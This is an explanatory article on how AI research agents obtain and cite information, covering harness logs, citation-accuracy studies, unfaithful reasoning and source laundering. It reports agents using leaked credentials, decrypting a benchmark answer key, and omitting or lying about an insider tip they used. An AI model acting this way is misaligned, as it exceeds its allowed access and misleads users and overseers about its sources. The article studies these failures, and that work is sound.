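# Tracking how AI research agents obtain their information

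## What does a citation leave out?

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out searches and other tool calls over many steps, then reports what it found. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer one. The user types a question, waits several minutes and receives a written report with links to sources. Unlike a search engine, a research agent can choose the next step itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the name only if the system, not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research.

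The links in such a report are citations, which point to documents where a reader can check a statement. A citation gives very little information about provenance, which covers where a piece of information originated, how somebody obtained it and what happened to it afterwards. When the author is human, readers tend to assume that the author read the document and found it in some ordinary way. Those assumptions are less reliable for an agent, which can run scores of searches in a few minutes, sometimes with access to private accounts and with nobody watching.

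### How a research agent works

An agent consists mainly of a model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which runs the model's tool calls and controls what text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Research agents have the same basic design.

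The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model writes a final reply, the loop ends. Otherwise, the model writes a request for a tool call, such as a keyword search or a command to print a file. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. In Codex, each call shares an identifier with its result, so a later reader can match the two.

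An agent can repeat this loop many times. According to Google's documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a typical task uses about 80 search queries and 250,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one). The more thorough version may use up to 160 queries and 900,000 tokens.

Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once, and a long task can exceed that limit. The harness then has to make room. When the text in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. Part of the replacement is an encrypted item that the user cannot read. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends a lighter measure, deleting the raw results of old tool calls, and asks "why would the agent need to see the raw result again?" The agent may well not need it to finish the task. But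 if the shortened text keeps a date and drops the name of the document that gave it, the model cannot name that document unless the harness has stored the original text and lets the model look it up.

On larger tasks, a lead agent splits the question among sub-agents, each with its own context window. Anthropic says a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so the lead agent can end up writing about documents it has never read.

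Anthropic's own research product adds citations even later. *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary of the design by the software vendor ZenML, describes a separate "CitationAgent" that starts after the research is over. It goes through the documents and the report and decides where citations belong. A citation added this way records that a sentence matches a document, but the research agent may have learned the fact from a different one.

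Users get more than links. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a "sources used" section and an activity history that shows how the research progressed. Google's agent can stream summaries of its intermediate reasoning, but only if the developer turns them on. An activity history helps, but readers still have to work out which entry each sentence is based on.

### The plant closure

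Suppose an analyst asks an agent when a manufacturer will close one of its plants. The agent searches the news and finds rumours but no date. It then searches public code and finds a file in which one of the manufacturer's programmers has left a password to the company's document server. It uses the password, opens an internal memo and reads that the plant will close on 30 June. Prompted by the memo, it searches the stock exchange's archive and finds a filing in which the company gives the same date. The agent's report says the plant will close on 30 June and cites the filing, but doesn't mention the memo.

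The password is a realistic detail. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure that its models searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for leaked API keys (strings that work as passwords between programs) and used such keys.

The citation is accurate, and a reader who follows it will find the date in the filing. But it doesn't show the memo, the password or the order in which things happened. An analyst who knew about them might well call a lawyer before passing the report on, or warn the manufacturer that its password is publicly visible. The analyst might also want to know whether the agent would have found the filing without the memo, which the citation doesn't show either.

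### Three questions in one link

A good citation lets readers check whether the source supports the claim, but it doesn't show how the agent obtained the information or whether it was allowed to.

A source supports a claim if its content gives reason to believe the claim, whether or not the agent used that source. Anyone can judge this by comparing the two texts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes support from influence, which covers whatever changed the agent's course. A false note in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting any claim. The filing in the plant example is nearly the opposite case, because it fully supports the date but the agent had the date before opening it.

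Reading the filing can't establish how the agent obtained the information. Another agent could go straight to the exchange's archive, find the filing at the first attempt, and write the same sentence with the same citation. Wang and colleagues make the general point that different runs can share the same claims and supporting evidence, so nobody can work out from these what happened in a run. Finding that out requires an acquisition record, which lists when and where the agent obtained each item, with what tool and credentials, and under what authority.

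Whether the agent was allowed to do what it did depends on that history and on the rules that applied. Product controls supply some of those rules. OpenAI's deep research reads from connected apps within the permissions of the user's account and takes no write actions there. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a training page, tells users to connect only sources they are authorised to access, and to confirm their rights before sharing a report externally. These controls govern apps that a user has chosen to connect, so they don't cover a password found in a public code file. The document server accepted the password, and its log would show an ordinary successful login, but that wouldn't establish that the agent was authorised to use it. The wording of the report doesn't establish this either. If the analyst's firm had been advising the manufacturer on the closure, it might have had every right to read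 the memo, and the finished report could have been identical.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) start from the reverse complaint in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. They argue that agent logs list the queries, the retrieved papers and the executed code, but do not show which evidence supports which claim. They want every key claim in a report to link to specific supporting evidence. That demand is sensible, but the sentence about the plant already meets it, so better links between claims and evidence would not reveal the memo. Similarly, a complete log of the run would not show that the filing supports the date.

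### Recorded, inferred and declared links

Reconstructing the plant case requires following its lineage, the links from an output back to the inputs it was made from. These links are not equally trustworthy, and Wang and colleagues sort them by how they were made. The harness writes recorded links as events happen (the survey's term is "instrumented"). A person or a model infers other links afterwards, and the agent itself asserts declared links.

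Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers, illustrates where recorded links can come from. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes how its harness writes every model call, tool call and result to an append-only log, from which an engineer can reconstruct the whole run. Because the log is outside the context window, it can keep messages that compaction removes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these messages are recoverable only if they were stored.

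Even a log of this kind can be incomplete. In the same design, a separate program fetches credentials from a vault when the agent calls certain outside tools, and the harness has no access to them. This protects well against theft, but it also means that the harness alone cannot record which credential gave access to what. The password in the plant example would probably still appear in the log, since the agent has to write it into a tool call to use it.

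Laid out link by link, the plant example looks like this:

| Link | What establishes it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| From the code search to the file with the password | The harness logged the call and its result | Recorded |
| From the password in the file to the password in the login | Someone compares the two strings | Inferred, with little doubt |
| From the memo to the search for the filing | Someone tests whether the search depended on the memo | Inferred, with more doubt |
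| From the filing to the date in the report | Someone reads the filing against the sentence | Inferred |
| From the date in the report to the filing, as its source | The agent wrote a citation | Declared |

The analyst would most want to know whether the memo led to the search, but a log does not show this. The log might show that the agent opened the memo at 10:04 and searched the archive at 10:06. Wang and colleagues do not count order in time as a link, since one step can follow another without depending on it. An investigator could run the task again without the memo and see whether the agent still searches the archive. One rerun would hardly be enough because, as Rasheed and colleagues note, a model may make different choices the next time. Another method is to track how information flows through the agent during the run. More detailed logging cannot replace these methods, because it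 would still record only what happened and when.

Declared links are the weakest kind because the only evidence for them is the agent's own output. The model generates a citation just as it generates the rest of the report. The citation may point to a document that does not support the claim, and researchers who check citations find many like this. It may also point to a document that supports the claim but that the agent did not use to reach it. Wang and colleagues extend the same caution to the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note that it never mentions. An investigator with a good log can catch a false declaration by comparing it with the log. An omission is harder to notice, because an accurate citation of the filing gives nobody a reason to open the log.

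Outsiders often have no log to inspect. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems, most of them built to automate machine-learning research. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A recorded link is also no more reliable than the log that holds it, and whoever keeps an ordinary log can usually edit it. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or any other protection against later changes in the descriptions of agent-logging systems they reviewed. The standard protections are cryptographic.

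A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. If the harness stores the memo's hash when the agent opens the memo, anyone who later has a copy can recompute the hash and see whether the copy matches. A hash alone does not show who made the entry, and a person able to rewrite the log could replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature identifies the signer through a pair of keys, a secret one that the signer keeps and a matching public one that the signer publishes. A program computes the signature from the secret key and the entry's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of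 the secret key signed exactly that entry. Neither tool tests whether the entry was true when the harness wrote it, so if a faulty harness logs the memo under the filing's name and signs the entry, the signature will still pass every check.

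## Can an agent's own account of its sources be believed?

Most of what an agent tells its user about its sources consists of declared links. These include the citations in the report, any reasoning the model writes out beforehand, and its replies if the user asks where a fact came from. Researchers have tested all of these, either by comparing citations with the cited pages or by planting a piece of information and checking whether the model mentions it. Agents built on leading models usually cite real pages on the right subject, but those pages are much less certain to support the sentences that cite them. Models also often use a questionable source without mentioning it in the answer.

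### Citations that don't support their claims

Early chatbots often made up their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study in which Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Those models wrote from memory. An agent that retrieves pages before it writes can copy their real addresses, which removes most of this problem, but a real page may still not support the sentence that cites it. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical answers, found such unsupported citations even in models that retrieve documents.

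Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured the problem in nine public search and research products in August 2025. Their software put 303 questions to each product through its website and collected the answers and links. It then split each answer into single statements and filled in two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement. The other marks which sources support the statement, in the judgement of a language model that reads the source text. Comparing the grids gives the main score:

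citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

In the paper's worked example, an answer contains seven citations and four of them are accurate, so it scores 57%.

Among the deep-research products, OpenAI's scored 79% on citation accuracy, You.com's 72%, Microsoft's Copilot 62% and Perplexity's 58%. Google's Gemini scored 50% according to the paper's table, but 40% according to its text. The products differed even more in the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported, which was 12.5% for OpenAI's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's could still score 58% because citation accuracy ignores statements without a citation, and its reports had only about one citation for every five statements. The judging model is another source of error, since its verdicts on 100 checks correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

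Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran a similar test on 14 models, most of them newer. They gave each model web search and a set of research questions. For every citation in the resulting reports, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
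|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (downloadable) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually miss these errors. The errors became more frequent when models could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine. If so, products that routinely run dozens of searches per report may be especially prone to these errors.

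Two of their scoring rules probably make the models look worse than they are. They treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, even those it may not have been meant to cover. They also fail any claim the judging model is uncertain about. Other tests give higher figures. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). This range makes it hard to give a single error rate for the industry. Even at 94%, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that don't support their claims.

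Some of these errors are closer to poor record-keeping than to invention. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, each with several agents that pass material to one another. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They classed a sentence as a hallucination if the material didn't support it. If the material did support it, they checked whether the material carried citations and whether the agent had passed them on.

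In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 85% of the errors in final reports began with the lead agent, which writes the report. Only about 31% of the lead agent's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the sentence matched the agent's material, but either the material had no citation or the agent had dropped it. The researcher agents, which prepare notes for the lead agent, made mistakes more often, in 71% of their sampled sentences compared with 31% of the lead agent's. Many of those mistakes presumably never reached a final report, since the lead agent uses only part of what it receives.

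Hirsch and colleagues then told the lead agent to avoid uncited material and gave it original excerpts in place of the researchers' notes. Citation recall, the share of claims that their citations support, rose by 5%. A language model made all of these classifications, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

### Papers written by agents

Some research agents also run experiments and write papers about them, so the numbers they report and their descriptions of code can be wrong too. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 such papers, 15 from each of five systems. The five included ScientistOne, which the same Google team had built. All the systems used the same Gemini model and worked on the same five computing problems.

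The auditors looked up every reference in academic databases. They reran the submitted code to see whether it produced the score in the paper, except for one problem whose scores depend on the hardware. They also had a language model compare each paper's description of its method with the code.

| System | Made-up references | Scores confirmed by rerun | Papers whose method matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|
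| Sakana AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

DeepScientist and AI-Researcher, which had the most made-up references, generate references from the model's memory. Sakana's system and ScientistOne take theirs from database searches and had no made-up ones. AutoResearchClaw had three, but they were one faulty entry repeated in three papers. The model copied it from a reading list that ships with the software, in which someone had given a real paper the wrong title.

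Several of the wrong scores were real numbers taken from the wrong place. One of the Sakana papers reported a score of 25.39, but the program submitted with it scored 22.79. The auditors traced the higher score to a side experiment on a variant of the program. Checking only that 25.39 appeared somewhere in the system's files would have missed the error.

ScientistOne did best, though its designers also designed the audit. It tags each number in a draft with a pointer to a line in the experiment log, and 627 of 639 numbers matched their lines to within 5%. Its one mismatch between method and code was serious. The paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code never calls one. Sakana's last figure in the table is partly unfair, because Meng and colleagues had to adapt the system heavily to problems it wasn't designed for.

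Automated reviewers can miss many fabricated claims. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites another audit, FabScore, which classed 21.2% of the claims in AI-written papers as fabrications and found that AI reviewers missed 86.2% of those fabrications.

### Citations added after the answer

A citation can pass all of these checks and still misreport where the answer came from. For example, a model that knows from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write that from memory and then cite whichever retrieved page agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, and the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.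 In the plant example, the filing meets the first two conditions but probably fails the third, because the agent already had the date.

To detect post-rationalization, researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to cite documents. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase contains no facts on its own, so a citation that moves to the altered passage suggests that the model is matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, and in 57% when the model had earlier marked it as relevant but not cited it.

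Those rates need a baseline, because the model might have cited some of the passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | phrase added) − P(model cites the passage | no phrase added)

The baseline matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The raw rate for these was 79–90%, but it was 100% without the added phrase, so the high rate doesn't show that the phrase attracted citations. Passages that the model had retrieved and ignored give a cleaner measure because their baseline was zero. On that measure, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved its citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets drawn from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. These lower figures don't show that models have improved since 2024, because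 both the model and the counting rule had changed.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary, the model cited the cartoon instead. The case also shows a weakness in the method, because a passage about the Joker that ends with those words comes fairly close to stating the answer, so citing it isn't absurd. The test also misses any citation that the model added after answering if it doesn't change when the researchers alter another passage. The rates could therefore be too high or too low.

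The same team tested three search agents that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. Two stayed close to the original model's rates and the third was slightly worse. The small differences are unsurprising because the reward did not depend on which passage the agent cited. The test would almost certainly have detected an effect of 7 percentage points or more. Neither experiment included the much larger models behind today's commercial research agents, so their rates remain unknown.

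### Sources that the answer leaves out

Citing a page that agrees with what the model learned about Berlin in training does little harm. Leaving out the real source is more serious when the user would object to it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models would acknowledge the hints that influenced their answers. They presented one kind of hint as coming from unauthorised access to the answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, across all the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

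Young repeated the experiment on 12 downloadable models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind. If the answer switched to the hinted one, a judging model checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The unauthorised-access hint changed the most answers, 3,232, and was also acknowledged most often, in 79.4% of those cases. When the hint was a false reminder that the model had chosen the same answer before, the reasoning acknowledged it in only 35.5% of the cases where the answer switched.

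The final answers mentioned the hints much less often than the reasoning did. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for telltale words. Of the answers that followed the unauthorised-access hint, 62.7% contained no such word although the reasoning did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, one of the newest models in the set, acknowledged hints in its reasoning most often (89.9% across all kinds), yet 92.5% of the time its answer omitted a hint that its reasoning mentioned. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of 819 answers.

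Part of this gap has innocent explanations. The prompt asked for one of four options, which leaves little reason to discuss sources. The hint was also in the prompt, so the user presumably already knew about it, unlike an analyst who has never heard of the memo. The word search was also crude. For the unauthorised-access hint, it looked for "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", so an answer that credited "the answer key" would count as an omission.

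Comparisons over time are even less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment against 39% in the earlier one, but Young's hints were more explicit and the answers were judged differently. On Young's data, swapping one automated judge for another raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These figures don't establish that newer models are more candid.

Young cites a result from Cornish and Rogers that may be the most relevant to research agents. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The internal memo in the plant example is a helpful hint, because it gives the right date and leads the agent to a document that confirms it. If research agents behave the same way, they will tend to leave out the sources that helped them find the right answer.

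### The insider-trading experiment

Unlike the hint experiments, a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues asked a model to account for what it had used. GPT-4 played an investment manager at a simulated firm and received an insider tip about a company. It often traded on the tip, then left the tip out when it reported the trade to its manager. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the model was not told to lie.

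*When Agents Collude* (2026) gives a more recent example of the same behaviour, though with a small model from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B. In its private reasoning, the model decided to keep the tip out of the report "to maintain plausible deniability". The report credited the trade to further market analysis, and when the manager asked about it, the model replied that it had been lucky. The model thus gave a false source as well as omitting the real one, and it repeated the denial when questioned.

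Shkolnikov argues that such episodes don't prove that a model set out to deceive. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and not admit it, which would look like deception even though the two flips are unrelated. In the GPT-4 experiment, the researchers also supplied the role, the pressure to perform and the tip, and changing the instructions had a large effect on how often the model made the trade.

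A better test, on this view, compares two possible lies. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains nothing. If a model favours the first lie and not the second, the advantage is probably influencing what it reports. Shkolnikov ran guessing games and stock-trading scenarios on two families of downloadable models. Some deceptive-looking behaviour appeared without this influence, but in other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured a deceptive reply.

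The coin-flipping program and a model that calculates the benefit of lying equally mislead an analyst who relies on the report, but the difference matters to the developer who has to fix the problem. Clearer instructions or less random sampling might help with the first, but a model that adjusts its account to what its reader knows could report its sources accurately whenever a check seems likely.

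### Agents that collected what nobody gave them

In the experiments above, researchers gave the model the questionable item. Agents also find such items on their own, as OpenAI's models did with the leaked API keys on GitHub.

Another case involved BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the test with several agents working together and found 11 problems where the answer had come from material about the test itself, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account. Most of these answers came from sources such as papers and blog posts, which an agent could come across in a normal search. But in two runs, the model inferred that it was probably in a test, worked out which one, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it.

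No one could have detected any of this from the answers, because they were correct. Anthropic's first round of checks also missed some cases. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document it publishes about a new model) reports that an improved check found three more in a single-agent test. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports nine more for that model.

Anthropic also blocked the leaked pages and gave Opus the 11 problems again, which is roughly what the analyst in the plant example would want. Opus still solved 8 of them. Sonnet 4.6, which also had 11 such problems in its multi-agent test, solved 5. The leak was probably unnecessary for most of the Opus problems, although a single rerun is weak evidence about any one of them. Opus's overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. These results don't change how the agents got the answers the first time.

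Opinions differ on how seriously to take the episode. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats it as damaging to the integrity of testing. A blogger's reply, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, calls Anthropic's presentation "disinformation". The blogger has a point if the answers were easy to unlock, since decrypting them would then be little evidence of the model's skill. How easy it was matters less for provenance, because the agents had still used a file that the test's makers did not intend them to read, and no one could have learned this from the answer alone.

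Many of these tests were set up in ways that more or less encouraged the conduct they recorded. Scheurer's team gave the model a profitable tip and put it under pressure to perform. Young's unauthorised-access hint included an explicit instruction to use the information. BrowseComp gives an agent access to the open web and scores its answer. Rates from such tests are a poor guide to how often an agent would do the same in real work.

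BrowseComp is the closest to ordinary use, because a research agent has the same tools and a similar task. In its multi-agent test, the count was 11 in 1,266, or just under 1%, and most of those were probably closer to accidents than to break-ins. A low rate could still matter to a firm that runs thousands of searches a week, particularly if readers can't tell the few bad cases from the rest by looking at the finished reports.

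### Why error and concealment need different remedies

Software can do a useful first check for citation errors, because the evidence is in the report and the pages it cites. Developers can prevent many of these errors by taking references from searches instead of the model's memory, and by giving the writing agent original text. None of these measures would reveal the memo in the plant example.

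Some rules meant to reduce errors could encourage agents to conceal their sources. ScientistOne checks every claim in a draft and removes those it can't trace to a declared source. Hirsch and colleagues told the lead agent to avoid uncited material. Suppose the agent in the plant example had to follow such rules after reading the memo. If it couldn't cite the memo, the easiest way to keep the date would be to find a public document that contained it. The report would then do well in a citation audit, even though the agent had learned the date from the memo.

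An investigator needs evidence that the model didn't write, such as the harness's log, to discover that an agent has left something out. Questioning the agent is unreliable, as the replies about the insider trade show. Its written reasoning is more informative than its answers, but in 11.8% of Young's cases neither mentioned the hint.

Training may also make an agent's account of its sources less reliable. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young suggests that rewards based only on the final answer may teach a model to leave suspicious-looking material out of that answer while still mentioning it in its reasoning. The experiment did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, penalising an agent whenever it reports using a forbidden source would probably reduce the admissions but not the use of such sources. With an independent log, a developer could penalise the forbidden access itself, whether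 or not the agent reported it.

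## How do weak sources come to look strong?

An agent can conceal nothing, cite every page accurately and still mislead readers about how good its evidence is. Source laundering means presenting information in a way that obscures its true origin, its weakness or how someone obtained it. An agent may do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident, such as when an agent counts many pages as separate evidence although they all repeat one weak source, or when it passes a finding to another agent without the doubts that came with it.

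### What five copies are worth

Suppose the agent in the plant example had found only five web pages reporting that the plant would close this year, and not the memo or the filing. Each page is right about such questions 70% of the time. Before reading them, the agent has no reason to favour either answer, so the odds of closure start at 1 to 1.

If the plant is going to close, a page will report a closure with probability 0.7. If it isn't, a page will wrongly report one with probability 0.3. Reading one such page therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Five pages whose errors are independent do this five times:

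(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

That is a probability of almost 99%. But if four of the pages copied the fifth, they would repeat its claim whether or not the plant was closing. The copies therefore add no evidence, and the odds stay at 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%. An agent that mistakes the copies for independent pages overstates the odds about thirtyfold. If the five pages derive from two independent originals, the odds are 5.4 to 1, or 84%.

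Real cases are rarely this simple. A newspaper that phones the manufacturer before repeating the story adds some evidence of its own. Pages can also share an error without copying one another, for example if five reporters rely on the same misinformed press officer.

Agreement between independent sources is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. Five independent pages are unlikely to give the same wrong closing date, so their agreement on a date would be much stronger evidence than their agreement on a yes-or-no question. For the same reason, pages that share a wrong date probably got it from one another or from a common source.

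### Finding copies by their mistakes

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses shared mistakes to detect copying between databases. In its example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Only database A is entirely correct, and D and E copied from C.

| Database | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
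| B | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| C | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| D | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| E | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

A majority vote picks the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy, because C's errors count three times.

The method asks how likely two databases' answers would be if they were independent, and how likely if one had copied the other. This depends on the error rate (ε), the share of its values that a copier copies (c) and the number of possible wrong answers (n). With illustrative values of 20%, 80% and 10, the formulas for a shared wrong answer give:

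P(same wrong answer | independent) = ε² ÷ n = 0.004

P(same wrong answer | copying) = cε + (1 − c)ε² ÷ n ≈ 0.161

Each shared wrong answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2, because accurate databases will agree even without copying, and a disagreement divides them by 5. C and D share two right answers and three wrong ones. Starting from even odds, that makes copying about 94,000 times as likely as independence. A and B share three right answers and disagree twice, which makes the odds about 14 to 1 against copying.

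A value from a known copier then counts as only part of a vote (0.2 with these figures), because the copier may have found some of its values independently. Ignoring D and E altogether gives the right employer for everyone except Carey, about whom A, B and C all disagree. Giving more weight to A, which has the best record on the other four, settles Carey's case too.

The program uses wrong answers to find the copiers, but identifying the wrong answers depends on knowing which sources copied. Dong and colleagues therefore have the program make a first guess at the true values, use it to estimate who copied whom, and then repeatedly revise both. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes later methods that also look for several sources that copied from one and for copying through intermediaries.

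A research agent usually has much less evidence. For example, five pages about one plant may share only one claim, which is too little for a statistical test. Unless the pages overlap on many other facts, the agent has to find out where each one got its information.

### The Niger uranium reports

Intelligence analysts have the same problem, which they call circular reporting. Information from one source arrives by several routes, so it seems independently confirmed. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), from a US inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, gives an example. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One included the purported text of an agreement for 500 tons.

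The story soon seemed to have several sources. In February 2002 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its own report, but it took the information from one of the foreign service's reports, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. France had also concluded that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 Washington learned that the French had used the same documents in their initial assessment, according to a Senate report quoted by Talking Points Memo, a political news site.

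The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it reviewed copies. The documents gave officials the wrong titles, and one dated a meeting to Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the original reports had also come from the forged documents, and issued a recall notice in April 2003. The story could look well supported without any deception by the agencies that passed it on.

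The Niger story is a limited example because most US agencies did not rely on it when they concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* also reports that a British inquiry found that the British government had intelligence from "several different sources" and called it credible. But the WMD Commission noticed the same effect in the President's Daily Brief, where a run of reports on one topic could look like confirmation even if they all came from one source.

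US intelligence analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. An analyst should cite "the most original source" that gives the information in a usable form, and describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, its access to the facts or a possible motive to deceive. The directive also strongly encourages analysts to summarize the whole set of sources, including which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". If a source may change or disappear, as a web page can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. Pangea Research describes a companion standard for public and commercial data, which covers repackaged data and the documentation of AI tools.

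Research agents could follow most of these rules, and a report that separated original sources from repetitions would be much more useful than a plain list of links. The rules might not have caught the Niger error, though, because the most original source American analysts had at first was the foreign service's report, and they couldn't see what that report relied on. The directive also doesn't explain how to establish that two sources are independent.

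### LaunderBench

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether language models notice that several pages depend on one weak source. Twelve models each received 100 questions, with five web pages per question. The pages were about invented towns, materials and people, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each page listed which of the others it cited, and all five ultimately depended on one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum guess or satire.

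In one scenario, four web pages, including an encyclopedia and a trade news site, give the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as a settled 924 °C, and all four cite the same blog. Its author, a hobbyist with a garage furnace, never got a clean thermometer reading and estimated the figure by instinct. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was "widely documented across multiple sources".

In 96 matched controls, at least two independent primary records supported the claim, such as a laboratory report and an entry in an alloy registry. Each model had to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. A good model would accept the controls and express doubt about the weak-origin claims. Another language model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. On a sample of 72 answers, its verdicts all matched the majority verdict of five human annotators.

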